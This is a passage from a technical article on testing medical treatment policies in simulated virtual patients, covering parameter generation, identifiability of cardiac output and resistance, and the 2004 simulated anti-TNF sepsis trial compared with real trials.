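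The equations guarantee that the pressures fit the estimated circulation, but another part of the network learns from the records how a dose changes resistance, and that estimate can be confounded. The estimates are also not unique, because doubling both the blood pumped per beat and the elasticity while halving the resistance gives exactly the same pressures. Blood pressure alone therefore cannot distinguish a strong heart with wide vessels from a weak heart with narrow ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their policy would improve outcomes. They suggest simulated trials in more detailed physiological models as a first step towards showing that such a policy is safe.

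Lyu and colleagues propose using evidence from trials, natural experiments and pharmacology to constrain the model. For example, a team could adjust a simulator until it reproduces RECOVERY's result for dexamethasone. That would correct the average effect of one drug at one dose in one kind of patient, but RECOVERY could then no longer serve as an independent check. Lyu and colleagues also suggest adding doctors' notes and X-ray images, which contain part of the reasoning behind each order, though any model trained only on records may still be confounded.

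Their other proposal is silent prospective use, in which the model runs on live patients and stores its predictions before doctors act, without showing the predictions to anyone. This prevents developers from tuning the model to outcomes they already know. But the patients still receive only what their doctors choose, so a silent run mainly tests forecasting again, and a confounded model can forecast well. Testing the model's predictions of how patients respond to treatment requires treatment to vary partly for reasons other than the patient's condition, such as a randomised trial or a drug shortage.

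The opposite-treatment control needs no new patients, only a list of treatments that every doctor agrees would be wrong. A buyer can ask for it before any policy is tested in the simulator. A vasopressor policy requires only a few checks. In the simulator, norepinephrine has to raise a low blood pressure and a drug that widens blood vessels has to lower it, both by about as much as doctors see at the bedside.

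## Building the virtual patients

Modellers create a population of virtual patients by running the same equations with many different sets of parameters, as Clermont's group did for the 1,000 patients in its 2004 simulated trial. They can draw each parameter from a plausible range, fit the simulator to real patients one at a time, or learn from a group of real patients how the parameters vary together and generate new patients that follow the same pattern.

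The mix of virtual patients can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a policy exceeds its limit on time below 65 mmHg in 30% of virtual patients with weak hearts and in 2% of the others. If 5% of the population have weak hearts, the policy fails in 3.4% of patients overall and meets the example criterion of 95% success. With the same policy and equations, but with weak hearts in 15% of the population, it fails in 6.2% and misses the criterion.

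### Drawing parameters from plausible ranges

The simplest method needs few patient records. Modellers set a plausible range for each parameter, draw a random value from it, and discard any patient whose simulated results are impossible. *Modeling age and sex variations of arterial pressure* describes 972 healthy virtual people aged 25 to 75 made this way and screened with six criteria for the heart and vessels. *Digital twin mathematical models suggest individualized hemorrhagic shock resuscitation strategies* compares treatments for blood loss in groups of 100 virtual pigs, whose parameters were drawn from the range of values that fitted real pigs.

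These ranges can produce combinations of values that no study has recorded, which is useful in a safety test. But both studies sampled each range uniformly, so values at the edges were as common as values in the middle, and 95% of the virtual patients doesn't correspond to 95% of any real group.

Drawing each parameter separately also ignores the links between them. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* (Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues, 2024) fits a circulation model to 27 experiments on sheep that lost blood and then received fluid, and lists the fitted values for each experiment. In the model, blood pressure is heart rate times blood pumped per beat times resistance. The first two rows below are real sheep from the paper, and the third combines values from both.

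| | Heart rate (per minute) | Blood per beat (mL) | Resistance (mmHg per L/min) | Blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep A | 144.7 | 15.3 | 35.7 | 79 |
| Sheep B | 78.1 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 99 |
| Sheep A with sheep B's blood per beat | 144.7 | 64.1 | 35.7 | 331 |

Sheep A's fast heart and narrow vessels make up for the small amount it pumps per beat. A program that draws heart rate, vessel narrowness and volume per beat independently can lose that compensation and produce an animal with a pressure of 331 mmHg. Chalumuri and colleagues report that independent draws in their earlier work gave many impossible subjects and still failed to reproduce normal and worst-case responses.

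A filter would remove this sheep, but less obvious errors get through. *A physiologically realistic virtual patient database for the study of arterial haemodynamics* (2021) warns that virtual patients can match the published statistics and still be unrealistic. In that study, the arteries on the left and right sides of the body did not match, because nothing in the method required them to. A reviewer should therefore ask for plots of pairs of parameters, such as heart rate against blood pumped per beat, for virtual and real patients side by side. Separate distributions for each parameter would look normal even if many of the virtual patients had unrealistic combinations of values.

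The filter can also hide failures of the policy. To check their model, Chalumuri and colleagues excluded every subject whose mean pressure left the range of 0 to 150 mmHg. If a developer applied the same rule to runs under the policy being tested, it would remove a patient whose pressure reached 160 mmHg because of an overdose, as if that patient were impossible. FDA offers this model and its generator of virtual subjects as a free testing tool, and in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* it advises users to identify irrelevant simulations in advance. The safest way is to filter on runs without the policy and report how many virtual patients were removed.

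### Fitting the simulator to real patients

The second method starts from a real patient's record and adjusts the parameters until the simulated curves match the measured ones as closely as possible. Chalumuri and colleagues fitted 22 parameters to each sheep experiment, using measurements taken every five or ten minutes for three hours. The typical error was under 10% for every variable. Because all the parameter values come from the same animal, their combination is usually realistic.

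Few hospital patients have such complete data. Paul, Karamitsou and colleagues (2024), in *Building virtual patients using simulation-based inference*, call this kind of fitting particularly challenging because clinical trial data can be sparse and noisy. Tivay, Kramer and Hahn, in *Collective Variational Inference for Personalized and Generative Physiological Modeling*, measured the effect of missing data in 23 sheep. They took records of blood pressure, cardiac output and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), hid two of the three for each animal, and fitted each animal separately to the remaining one. The median error in predicting the hidden blood pressures was 35 mmHg, which is too large to be useful for a limit set at 65 mmHg.

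Fitting also gives only one virtual patient per record. To create more, Chalumuri and colleagues divided the parameters into four groups, for blood volume, heart rate, blood pumped per beat and blood pressure. Each new virtual animal combines four whole groups, each from a different sheep, which preserves the relationships between parameters within a group but breaks those between groups. The 27 experiments give more than 400,000 possible combinations.

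They compared samples of up to 50,000 of these virtual animals with real ones, including 12 anaesthetised pigs that were not used in the fitting. Only about 60% of the virtual animals in the sheep tests and 40% in the pig tests stayed within the physiological limits, which were generous (a heart rate of up to 300, for example). In a typical test, fewer than 2% came within 25% of the real animal on every variable.

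For a typical real animal, 98% of measurements in sheep and 99% in pigs fell inside the range spanned by the virtual animals. But that range included only the virtual animals that already resembled the real one, and they all started from values close to its own. The figures therefore show that the generator can produce a match for most animals, but they do not show whether it produces each kind of animal about as often as it occurs.

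One pig had no match among the 50,000. Its blood pressure stayed at about 30 mmHg for two hours although its heart was pumping a normal amount again. Chalumuri and colleagues attribute this to the anaesthetic, since none of the conscious sheep had responded this way. Normal output with very low pressure means that the blood vessels are wide open, as in septic shock, so the generator failed to reproduce the animal that most resembled a patient with sepsis. FDA states that nobody has studied the model in patients and that its developers did not design or test it for sepsis or for use with vasopressors.

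### Two patients with the same blood pressure

Even a perfect fit may not give the right parameters. A parameter is identifiable if the available measurements allow only one value for it. Blood pressure alone cannot identify cardiac output and resistance, the two quantities that matter most to a vasopressor policy, because they appear in the MAP equation only as a product. The two invented patients below therefore have the same pressure despite different outputs and resistances. A dose of vasopressor raises resistance by 30% in both, but output falls by 20% in the weak heart and by 5% in the strong one.

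| | Weak heart | Strong heart |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac output before (L/min) | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Resistance before | 1,100 | 550 |
| CVP (mmHg) | 5 | 5 |
| **MAP before (mmHg)** | **60** | **60** |
| Cardiac output after | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Resistance after | 1,430 | 715 |
| **MAP after** | **62** | **73** |

A policy that uses only blood pressure will give both patients the same dose. The patient with the strong heart ends with a blood pressure well above 65 mmHg, while the patient with the weak heart gains 2 mmHg and loses a fifth of their blood flow, so their organs probably get less oxygen than before.

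The safe doses for the two hearts are far apart. If output kept falling in the same proportion as resistance rose, the strong heart would need only an 11% rise in resistance to reach a pressure of 65. The weak heart would never reach 65, because its pressure would peak at about 62 and then decline. Once resistance had risen by 50%, its pressure would be back at 60 and its output down to 2.7 L/min. A policy that raises the dose whenever the pressure is below 65 would keep raising it past that point.

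An algorithm that fits the simulator to pressure readings will accept any pair of values whose product is 4,400, such as 4 × 1,100 or 8 × 550. If it returns only the strong heart, the policy passes without being tested on the weak one. Nanayakkara's hybrid model had the same ambiguity.

Watching the response to a dose helps, but it may not be enough to tell the two patients apart. If the patient with the strong heart had vessels that barely respond to the drug, and resistance rose by only 5%, that patient's pressure would also go from 60 to 62. This patient may need more vasopressor, while the patient with the weak heart needs less of it or a drug that strengthens the heart. Measuring cardiac output, for example by ultrasound, would distinguish the two immediately.

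*HIPNO* (2026) is a neural network that estimates the state of the circulation from an electrocardiogram and a light sensor on the skin. It deals with the problem by estimating only the quantities that these signals can determine, which leaves the absolute scale undetermined. According to the paper, absolute values would require an independent measurement of flow or of the arteries' elasticity.

A team building a simulated trial can test identifiability by repeating the fit from several random starting points, as Chalumuri and colleagues did. If equally good fits end at different parameter values, all of those versions of the patient belong in the population.

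### Learning how patients vary

The third method estimates each individual's parameters and the pattern across the group at the same time. Jin-Oh Hahn's group at the University of Maryland developed the version that Tivay, Kramer and Hahn used for their 23 sheep. Their model has 14 parameters per animal, and it draws a new animal with

$$\theta=\mu+L\varepsilon$$

where *θ* is the new animal's list of parameters, *μ* is the typical animal, and *ε* is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve. The matrix *L* turns these random numbers into linked deviations, so that an animal with more blood than average can also tend to have a higher cardiac output.

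To find *μ* and *L*, an algorithm looks for the values that maximise, leaving out the terms for uncertainty,

$$\sum_i\Big[\log p(\text{data}_i\mid\theta_i)+\log p(\theta_i\mid\mu,L)\Big]-\text{penalty}$$

The first term rewards parameters that reproduce animal *i*'s measurements. The second rewards parameters that are plausible given the rest of the group, which fills gaps in one animal's data with information from the others. The 14 linked parameters have 105 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from 23 animals, so the penalty keeps the variation small unless the data clearly support more.

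When Tivay and colleagues repeated the test with two of the three measurements hidden, the median error for blood pressure fell from 35 to 10 mmHg. The new virtual sheep also looked realistic, whereas some of those based on separate fits had a pressure above 100 mmHg just after heavy bleeding.

The same mechanism may make the virtual population too uniform. If the data contain little information about a parameter, the method moves every animal's value towards the group's, which narrows the spread. The paper also notes that any bias in the original animals is likely to reappear in the virtual ones.

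### Predicting a controller's performance

Hahn's group then tested whether such a population could predict the result of an experiment that had not been used to build it. The policy was a closed-loop controller, a device that measured a patient's blood pressure and automatically adjusted the rate of a fluid infusion.

Hahn and Chalumuri (2024) describe in *Generative Physiological Model-Based Prediction of Physiological Closed-Loop System Performance* how their group built a virtual patient generator from data on 27 sheep and 12 pigs that had lost blood and received fluid. The group ran a closed-loop controller on the virtual animals and compared the results with those of 13 other pigs treated by the same controller. The generator predicted the performance measures adequately except for overshoot, the amount by which pressure rises past the target. They explain that the animals used to build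 the generator had shown less overshoot than the test pigs.

A safety test needs to measure overshoot accurately, because staff cannot easily remove excess fluid from a patient. The generator simulated the typical course of treatment well but did poorly on overshoot, which was underrepresented in its data.

A later journal article, apparently about the same pigs, reports more positive results. In *Comparative Assessment of In Vivo and In Silico Evaluation*, Chalumuri, Sampson and colleagues (2026) bled anaesthetised pigs until their mean pressure reached 45 mmHg, then used the controller to raise it to 70 mmHg at a slow or a fast setting. They excluded two of the 13 pigs because of hardware faults. The simulation predicted how quickly the pressure rose, how far it overshot, how long it took to settle and whether the error grew over time. It also reproduced the difference between the two settings.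 The article may have used a different version of the model, which would explain why its overshoot result differs from the earlier one.

Few simulators used to evaluate treatment policies have passed a test as direct as this, but it covered only one controller, one kind of injury and 11 animals. If one pig in ten responded dangerously to the controller, a group of 11 would have a 31% chance of containing no such pig.

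For vasopressors, the nearest equivalent is the generator described in *Development of a Virtual Patient Generator for Simulation of Vasopressor Resuscitation* (Kao, Chalumuri and colleagues, 2025), which was built with the same statistical method. On average, 98.1% of its virtual patients were physiologically possible and 74.3% adequately replicated the test subjects. The underlying experiments used one drug to widen the blood vessels and phenylephrine to narrow them again. In septic shock, the vessels often respond poorly to vasopressors, so these figures don't apply to sepsis.

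Some tests can use only a few virtual patients. In *A Generative Approach to Testing the Performance of Physiological Control Algorithms*, Tivay, Bighamian and colleagues connected a fluid controller to a real pump and a real patient monitor, so every run had to take place in real time. They used nine virtual subjects, consisting of a typical subject and one on either side of it along each of the four directions in which the population varied most. From these they estimated that the controller would give 696 mL of fluid on average, with a standard deviation of 317 mL. Nine well-chosen subjects can give a reasonable estimate of an average and a spread, but they may not include the rare patient in whom a policy fails.

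*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Modeling and Stochastic Radial Basis Function Predictive Control* (2026) compares three controllers on only four virtual patients. Each patient had a different pattern of bleeding, so a controller's poor result in one case could be due to either the patient or the bleeding.

### Patients missing from the population

Generating more virtual patients does not add kinds of patient that the original data lacked. *Detection of Internal Hemorrhage via Sequential Inference* uses a generator derived from five sheep. If one animal in 20 responds unusually to treatment, a group of five will contain no such animal 77% of the time, and a group of 27 will contain none 25% of the time. The pigs in Chalumuri and colleagues' study were three to four months old and had passed a veterinary examination, so the study excluded frail animals by design.

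Having too few high-risk virtual patients usually makes the overall results look better, so the problem is hard to see there. A team can check for it by counting the virtual patients in each important subgroup, such as people over 80 or with heart failure, and reporting failures separately for each. If a population of 1,000 includes 50 frail patients and none of them has a failure, the result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6% in frail people. The team can generate extra frail patients to estimate that rate more precisely, then weight them by their true share of the population when calculating the overall rate.

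Starting states taken from hospital records can have a similar gap. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with septic shock, 100 of them with very weak hearts, and 40 of those 100 die before staff have recorded a full set of measurements. A population built from complete records will contain 60 patients with very weak hearts out of 960, or about 6% instead of 10%. One sign of this gap is that deaths or severe drops in blood pressure are rarer under simulated usual care than in the hospital. The team should compare the patients it excluded with those it kept, starting with how many died.

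Records from a single hospital also reflect that hospital's treatment practices. If its emergency department gives three litres of fluid before patients reach intensive care, the virtual patients will start with fairly full blood vessels. A policy that gives little fluid may work well for them but badly in a hospital that gives one litre. Comparing the starting values and earlier treatment with those from a second hospital would show the difference.

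### Parameters that change during the illness

Most of these populations keep each patient's parameters fixed throughout the run. That may be reasonable for a three-hour haemorrhage experiment, but sepsis lasts for days, and the vessels' leakiness and response to drugs change during that time. If the vessels became less sensitive to norepinephrine overnight, a policy that set the right dose in the first hour and never revised it would be underdosing by morning. In a simulator with fixed parameters, it would look as good as a policy that keeps adjusting.

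A team can detect this fault by fitting the simulator to the first six hours of a patient's record and predicting the next 18. If the errors grow steadily in one direction, the patient has changed in a way the simulator does not reproduce. Simulators for blood glucose control can replay the hourly insulin sensitivity of real patients. A team simulating vasopressor treatment could at least make the drug response change over time at several plausible rates.

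### Finding the parameters that matter

No team can measure every parameter well, so it needs to know which ones could change the verdict. Sensitivity analysis answers this by changing the parameters and recording how much the output moves. Kanal, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a mathematical model of heart rate response*, used the Morris method on the eight parameters of a heart-rate model for sheep. For each parameter they calculated

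$$EE_i=\frac{H(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_i+\Delta,\dots,\theta_k)-H(\theta)}{\Delta}$$

which is the change in heart rate *H* when parameter *i* increases by *Δ* and the others stay the same, divided by *Δ*. They repeated this from many random starting points. A high average means that the parameter has a strong influence, and a wide spread means that its influence depends on the values of the others.

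The ranking also changed over time. One parameter for the effect of fluid on heart rate ranked last of eight at 30 minutes, just before the infusion began, but third at every later time Kanal and colleagues checked. A team that analyses only the first hours of a policy could therefore dismiss a parameter that becomes important on the second day. The researchers also tested whether to drop the weakest parameters by refitting the model without them. The full version gave the best balance of fit and simplicity in 14 of 21 cases.

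In the example of the two hearts, the vasopressor raises the pressure from 60 to at least 65 only if cardiac output falls by no more than 16%. This limit is the result to examine in a safety test. It drops to 13% if the drug raises resistance by 25% instead of 30%, so the team has to vary the drug's effects on resistance and cardiac output together. The team then needs real patient measurements of how far output falls at that dose. Without them, the simulated pass rate depends mostly on how many patients with weak hearts the modellers decided to include.

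## Running the trial: the 2004 simulation of anti-TNF treatment for sepsis

Clermont, Bartels and colleagues (2004) simulated a trial of antibodies that bind TNF, one of the signals that strengthen inflammation. These antibodies had protected animals from sepsis but had done little for patients. *In silico design of clinical trials* reports an average benefit of about 3.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients across 11 trials with 7,265 patients.

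An effect that small is hard to detect. If 40% of patients die on placebo, a trial needs about 7,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point drop in mortality, which is roughly the number in all 11 trials combined. The small average effect has two possible explanations. The drug may do almost nothing for anyone, or it may save many patients and kill nearly as many others. The second is plausible because TNF helps immune cells kill bacteria but also helps them damage healthy tissue. If it is true, the drug could still be useful to doctors who knew whom to treat.

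### A thousand patients and nine regimens

The team added a term for an antibody that removes TNF to its equations for infection and inflammation. The 1,000 virtual patients did not correspond to real people. Each had a different combination of bacterial load, bacterial virulence, and tendencies to start and restrain an inflammatory response. They also differed in their antibiotic treatment and in when they were admitted.

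Every patient went through the simulation once without the antibody and once under each of nine regimens, which combined three doses with three durations (6, 24 and 48 hours). A clinical trial with ten groups of 1,000 people would need more patients than the 11 real trials enrolled in total.

The team classified patients as dead or alive by their level of tissue dysfunction at one week. The patients fell into two clearly separate groups, one recovering and one not, so moving the cutoff slightly would have changed few outcomes.

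| Regimen | Survival at one week | Change from no treatment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-TNF | 62.9% | |
| Lowest dose for 48 hours (best result) | 80.8% | +17.9 |
| Middle dose for 24 hours | 69.0% | +6.1 |
| Highest dose for 24 hours (worst result) | 56.3% in the paper's table, 57.1% in its abstract | −6.6 or −5.8 |

The same drug could therefore prevent almost half of the deaths or cause extra ones, depending on the dose and how long it was given. The highest dose did worse over 24 hours than over 48, so harm did not simply increase with the total amount of drug. The four-equation model of Reynolds and colleagues is similarly sensitive to dose.

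### The same patient with and without the drug

A clinical trial compares two groups of people because nobody can both receive a drug and go without it. A simulator can restart a virtual patient from the same state, change only the treatment, and so record both outcomes. For the middle dose over 24 hours, Clermont and colleagues found that 242 simulated patients lived only with the drug and 181 lived only without it. These two numbers and the survival rate without treatment determine how many patients lived either way and how many died either way.

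| | Lives with anti-TNF | Dies with anti-TNF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lives without it** | 448 | 181 (harmed) | 629 |
| **Dies without it** | 242 (helped) | 129 | 371 |
| **Total** | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

A clinical trial, however large, would show only the survival rate in each group. Here those rates would be 62.9% and 69.0%, a gain of 6.1 points. A drug that helps 61 patients in 1,000 and harms none would produce that result, and so would one that helps 371 and harms 310. Doctors would probably welcome the first drug, but they would want to know much more before prescribing the second.

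This makes paired outcomes attractive for a safety test, where a good average can hide patients whom the policy kills. But the number harmed is the hardest result to check, because no clinical data contain the same count. A simulator could exactly match the survival rates in both groups of a real trial and still be badly wrong about how many patients the drug harmed.

The table also shows that the simulated drug changed the outcome of 423 patients, or 42%. Among those who would have died without it, 65% survived with it, and among those who would have lived without it, 71% survived with it. A patient's outcome without the drug therefore barely predicted the outcome with it. That is a lot of influence on individual patients for an antibody whose results in real trials barely differed from those of placebo. Doctors would expect a drug that decides the outcome for four patients in ten to clearly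 help or clearly harm some recognisable groups.

With 1,000 virtual patients, the 6.1-point gain also has a margin of sampling error of about four points in either direction.

Pairing is straightforward here because the equations contain no randomness. In a simulator with built-in chance, such as An's model of single cells, a careless comparison would make even a drug that does nothing appear to help some patients and harm others. Suppose a virtual patient has a 40% chance of dying in any run, with or without the drug. If the treated and untreated runs use different chance events, the patient will die untreated and live treated 24% of the time, and the reverse will happen equally often. An analyst who counted pairs would therefore report that the drug had saved 24% of patients and killed another 24%.

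Using the same random seed for both runs removes this error for an inert drug. It helps less with an active drug, because once the drug changes one cell's behaviour, the remaining random numbers may apply to different events. Simulating each patient many times with and without the drug and comparing the two death rates is safer. This gives the change in that patient's risk of death, so the labels "helped" and "harmed" no longer fit exactly.

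### Choosing whom to treat

The team next tried to predict which patients the drug would help. Clermont, Kumar and Bartels (2004), in *Predicting the response to therapy from a mathematical model*, a conference poster on the same trial, describe a statistical model that sorts patients into four classes: helped by treatment, harmed by it, alive either way and dead either way. It is a logistic model, which in its standard form gives each class *k* the probability

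$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,b_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\,b_j\cdot x}}$$

Here *x* is the list of a patient's measurements and *b*<sub>k</sub> is the list of weights that the fitting procedure chooses for class *k*. The measurements included blood pressure, cell counts, TNF, IL-6, IL-10 and three substances involved in clotting. The team took them when the illness was detected and again 60 minutes later, so the model could also use whether each one was rising or falling.

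Researchers could not fit this model directly to hospital records because nobody knows which class a real patient belongs to. A survivor who received the drug may have been helped by it or might have survived anyway.

Clermont and colleagues tested the model on a separate group of simulated patients. They scored how well it separated the harmed patients from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. IL-6 alone scored 0.72 and the full model scored 0.98. Under the model's recommendations, 26.5% of the patients would have received the antibody and 2.4% would have been harmed by it. Giving it to everyone would have harmed 14.8%.

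The drop from 14.8% to 2.4% overstates the improvement, because both figures are shares of the whole group and the model selected only about a quarter of it for treatment. Giving the drug to a random 26.5% of patients would have harmed about 3.9% of the group. Among the patients who received it, the harmed share fell from 14.8% to 9%, but about one treated patient in 11 would still have died because of the treatment. The value of the rule also depends on how many of the patients it left untreated would have benefited.

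The same equations generated both the new group of patients and the first, so testing the statistical model on the new group can show whether it overfitted the first 1,000 patients, but not whether the equations are wrong. A score of 0.98 is less surprising given that the measurements were variables in the equations that determined the outcome. A hospital laboratory measures these substances with error and usually with a delay, and a real patient's survival also depends on much that no blood test covers.

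Taking measurements at detection and again after an hour, then deciding whether to treat, is a small treatment policy. It involves one decision per patient, whereas the AI Clinician makes one every four hours.

### The prediction for patients with high IL-6

The simulation's prediction for patients with high IL-6 could be compared with real data. Doctors had suspected that anti-TNF treatment would work best in patients with the strongest inflammation, and two large trials had used IL-6 to select them. Among simulated patients with high IL-6, the predicted gain in survival was 26.4 points, more than the best regimen achieved in the whole cohort.

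Both real trials tested afelimomab, a fragment of a mouse antibody, at 1 mg per kg every eight hours for three days. A rapid test identified patients with more than about 1,000 picograms of IL-6 per millilitre of blood. *Randomized, placebo-controlled trial of the anti-tumor necrosis factor antibody fragment afelimomab* (Reinhart, Menges and Gardlund, 2001) reports the European and Israeli trial, RAMSES. *Efficacy and safety of the monoclonal anti-tumor necrosis factor antibody* (Panacek, Marshall and colleagues, 2004) reports the North American trial, MONARCS. Unlike RAMSES, MONARCS also randomised patients with low IL-6.

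| Trial and group | Patients | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on afelimomab | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMSES, high IL-6 (Reinhart and colleagues) | 446 | 57.7% | 54.0% | 3.7 |
| MONARCS, high IL-6 (Panacek and colleagues) | 998 | 47.6% | 43.6% | 4.0 |
| MONARCS, low IL-6 (Panacek and colleagues) | 1,636 | 28.6% | 25.5% | 3.1 |

The simulation paper gives the two real gains as 4.0 and 6.9 points. The 6.9 matches neither published report. Panacek and colleagues also report a gain adjusted for differences between the groups, but that figure is 5.8. The choice of figure makes little difference to the conclusion, since the simulated gain was between four and seven times the real one.

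Bad luck in the real trials cannot explain this gap. Allowing for chance, the true gain could be as high as about 13 points in RAMSES and 10 in MONARCS, both far below the predicted 26.4. If the prediction had been right, a trial of about 100 patients would probably have detected the benefit. RAMSES had randomised more than four times as many when it stopped early, because a planned interim analysis had found that a positive result was very unlikely (Reinhart, 1998, *Treatment of severe sepsis in patients with highly elevated IL-6 levels*).

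The MONARCS results for low-IL-6 patients contradict another part of the simulation. In the simulator, a patient's IL-6 level was moderately informative about harm and strongly related to benefit. In MONARCS, the drug's apparent benefit was almost the same in both groups, at 4.0 points for patients with high IL-6 and 3.1 for those with low IL-6. That difference is far too small to support the claim in the review *Targeting the host response in sepsis* that patients with low IL-6 did not benefit. Even the gain in the high-IL-6 group was statistically significant only after adjustment. IL-6 identified patients who were likely to die, but there is little sign that it identified those the drug would save.

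Other attempts to find the right patients have given mixed results. *Towards personalized medicine*, a review of immune treatments for sepsis, describes a trial of another anti-TNF antibody that found no benefit in its 80 patients overall. Patients with high TNF who received a high dose seemed to do well, with six of seven (86%) surviving, but that is too few patients to guide the choice of treatment. Compared with such a small group, a simulated trial with 1,000 patients can seem much more convincing than it is.

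Together, the trials suggest that anti-TNF drugs have a small benefit. *Targeting the host response in sepsis* cites a combined analysis of 17 trials with more than 8,000 patients, which found a small but statistically significant fall in deaths within 28 days. In a trial of COVID-19 pneumonia summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 10.1% of patients died on the anti-TNF drug infliximab and 14.5% on placebo. The difference in deaths did not count as significant because the drug had missed the trial's main goal, faster recovery.

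### The limits Clermont and colleagues stated

The paper lists reasons to distrust its own numbers. The team calibrated the model qualitatively, mostly from experiments on mice, so its curves rise and fall in a plausible order without matching measured levels in patients. As a result, although afelimomab patients received 1 mg per kg, the model can't show whether that corresponds to its lowest dose, its highest or something in between.

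The simulation is also hard to refute for the same reason. The effects of its nine regimens on survival ranged from a loss of six or seven points to a gain of almost 18. The real average of 3.2 falls within this range, but so do almost all results from trials of sepsis drugs. The prediction for patients with high IL-6 was more useful because it was specific enough for a trial to refute.

Another limit is that other sets of constants could have reproduced the same mouse data equally well, and might have divided the patients differently into helped and harmed. A team repeating the work today could run the trial under many such sets and report the range of results. If the number harmed by the middle dose varied between 50 and 300, the figure of 181 would mean little.

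The virtual patients also had no chronic disease. Real patients in sepsis trials often have heart failure, diabetes or cancer, and some die of these conditions regardless of their TNF levels. Including such patients would lower the predicted benefit, but probably not from 26.4 points to 4.0. For that, the drug would have to give no benefit to about 85% of real patients and work exactly as simulated in the rest.

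The one-week limit also leaves out deaths from later infections, whereas the trials counted deaths over 28 days. Science News' *In Pixels and in Health*, an article on simulated cells, reports that patients with runaway inflammation more commonly die of later infections, which take hold because the inflammation has paralysed the rest of the immune system. A drug that suppresses TNF could in principle make those infections more likely. *Assessing Monoclonal and Polyclonal Antibodies in Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a review of antibody trials, reports no increase in secondary infections in MONARCS, so the omission may not have mattered for afelimomab, but it could matter for a stronger drug or a longer course.

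The same review reports that 23.6% of the MONARCS patients on afelimomab developed antibodies against the mouse protein in the drug, compared with 6.3% on placebo. The antibodies had no visible effect on the patients' health. The simulation could not have shown this response, because a simulated drug does only what its equation specifies, and real drugs often have effects that nobody would have thought to include.

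### An's trials with simulated cells

In the same year, Gary An published simulated trials of drugs against inflammatory signals, using the single-cell model. He had built the model partly to see whether existing knowledge was enough to explain how sepsis behaves. According to Vodovotz and colleagues, most researchers were still looking for an undiscovered molecule, while the modellers suspected that what was missing was an understanding of how the known parts interact.

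In 2004, An simulated drugs that had already been tested in clinical trials and hypothetical treatments, including combinations. Neither the single drugs nor the simple combinations worked. According to *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a later paper from An's group, the 2004 simulated trials gave no guidance on what might work instead. The group has since used the same model to search for more complicated policies that adjust several signals at once.

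An's team concluded that the model could have predicted the failures of the 1990s trials from the biological data available when those trials were designed. *In Pixels and in Health* reports An's view that doctors would not necessarily have cancelled the trials, but that simulations might have led them to re-examine some of their assumptions.

One such assumption was the length of treatment. In An's model, patients who developed late organ failure still had raised inflammation after two weeks, but the drug trials had given a single dose or one day of treatment. Vodovotz and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may have contributed to the failures. The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the afelimomab trials treated patients for three days and the gain was still about four points.

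### What reproducing a known failure proves

Both teams could say that their simulators agreed with the failed trials, but their results had conflicting implications for further trials. Clermont's suggested that anti-TNF could save many lives at a low dose over two days, or in carefully selected patients. An's suggested that no single anti-inflammatory drug would work, so improving the dose or patient selection would be a waste of effort. A drug company deciding whether to pay for another trial in 2004 would have received contrary advice from the two simulations.

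This is because a small average effect is easy to reproduce. A simulator can produce one by making the drug weak, by making its benefits and harms cancel out, or by having patients die of causes the drug does not affect. Even a simulator that hardly responds to drugs will produce one, as the TWICE record model did. Suppose a faithful simulator would reproduce a given failed trial nine times out of ten, allowing for chance in the simulation. A simulator in which drugs have no effect would reproduce it nearly every time, so a match is slightly stronger evidence for that simulator than for the faithful one.

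The problem is particularly bad in sepsis, because almost every drug aimed at the immune system has failed. Someone with no model could have predicted almost every result correctly by always predicting failure. In the 1990s, activated protein C was the only one of these drugs that seemed to help. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after a further trial found no benefit, so a team that had adjusted its simulator to reproduce the earlier success would have fitted it to a result that the later trial did not confirm.

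If the combined analysis is right and anti-TNF prevents about three deaths per 100 patients, then a simulator that finds no effect has missed a real benefit. A simulated trial with 100 patients in each group would detect a benefit of that size less than one time in ten. Its result would therefore match those of the small clinical trials because both had too few patients to detect the benefit.

Another weakness is that the RAMSES result was already known, since Reinhart had made it public six years before the simulations appeared. Modellers who use only data from before a trial still decide which findings to include and which uncertain constants to accept, and they tend to keep looking for errors until the output seems right. A match with a known result is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, even when the modellers are honest.

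A harder test is to require one unchanged version of a simulator to reproduce the results of both treatments that work and treatments that don't. For an inflammation model, the list could include early antibiotics, which should save patients; the old high-dose steroid courses, which made survival worse; and afelimomab, which should help slightly at most. A simulator in which drugs do nothing fails on the antibiotics, and one that exaggerates drug effects, as Clermont's did for patients with high IL-6, fails on afelimomab. Someone commissioning a simulated trial can ask for these results before looking at any for the new treatment, and should ask how many versions of the model the team tried before one passed.

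## Testing a policy that was trained in a simulator

The researchers in the 2004 trials chose which treatments to simulate. A training algorithm instead tries a huge number of treatments in the simulator and keeps those that score best. Some of these would help real patients. Others score well only because the simulator is wrong about them, and the scores don't show which are which. In the TWICE record model, for example, potassium chloride seemed to help patients who already had too much potassium, so a policy trained in that model could learn to give it to them.

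Even random errors make a trained policy look better than it is. Suppose that each of the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations would give a patient a 60% chance of survival, but the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The policy will choose the combination with the highest predicted survival, which will be about 66% on average. A doctor who doesn't consult the simulator is as likely to choose a dose with an underestimated survival rate as one with an overestimated rate, so the policy will seem about six points better than the doctor when the two are equally good.

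Testing the policy on new virtual patients doesn't remove this bias, because they follow the same rules as the old ones. Clermont's test of which patients to treat had the same limitation. An's single-cell model of sepsis is a good case to study because his group and its collaborators have developed policies in it for years and have taken all their survival figures from it.

### A search for any treatment that works

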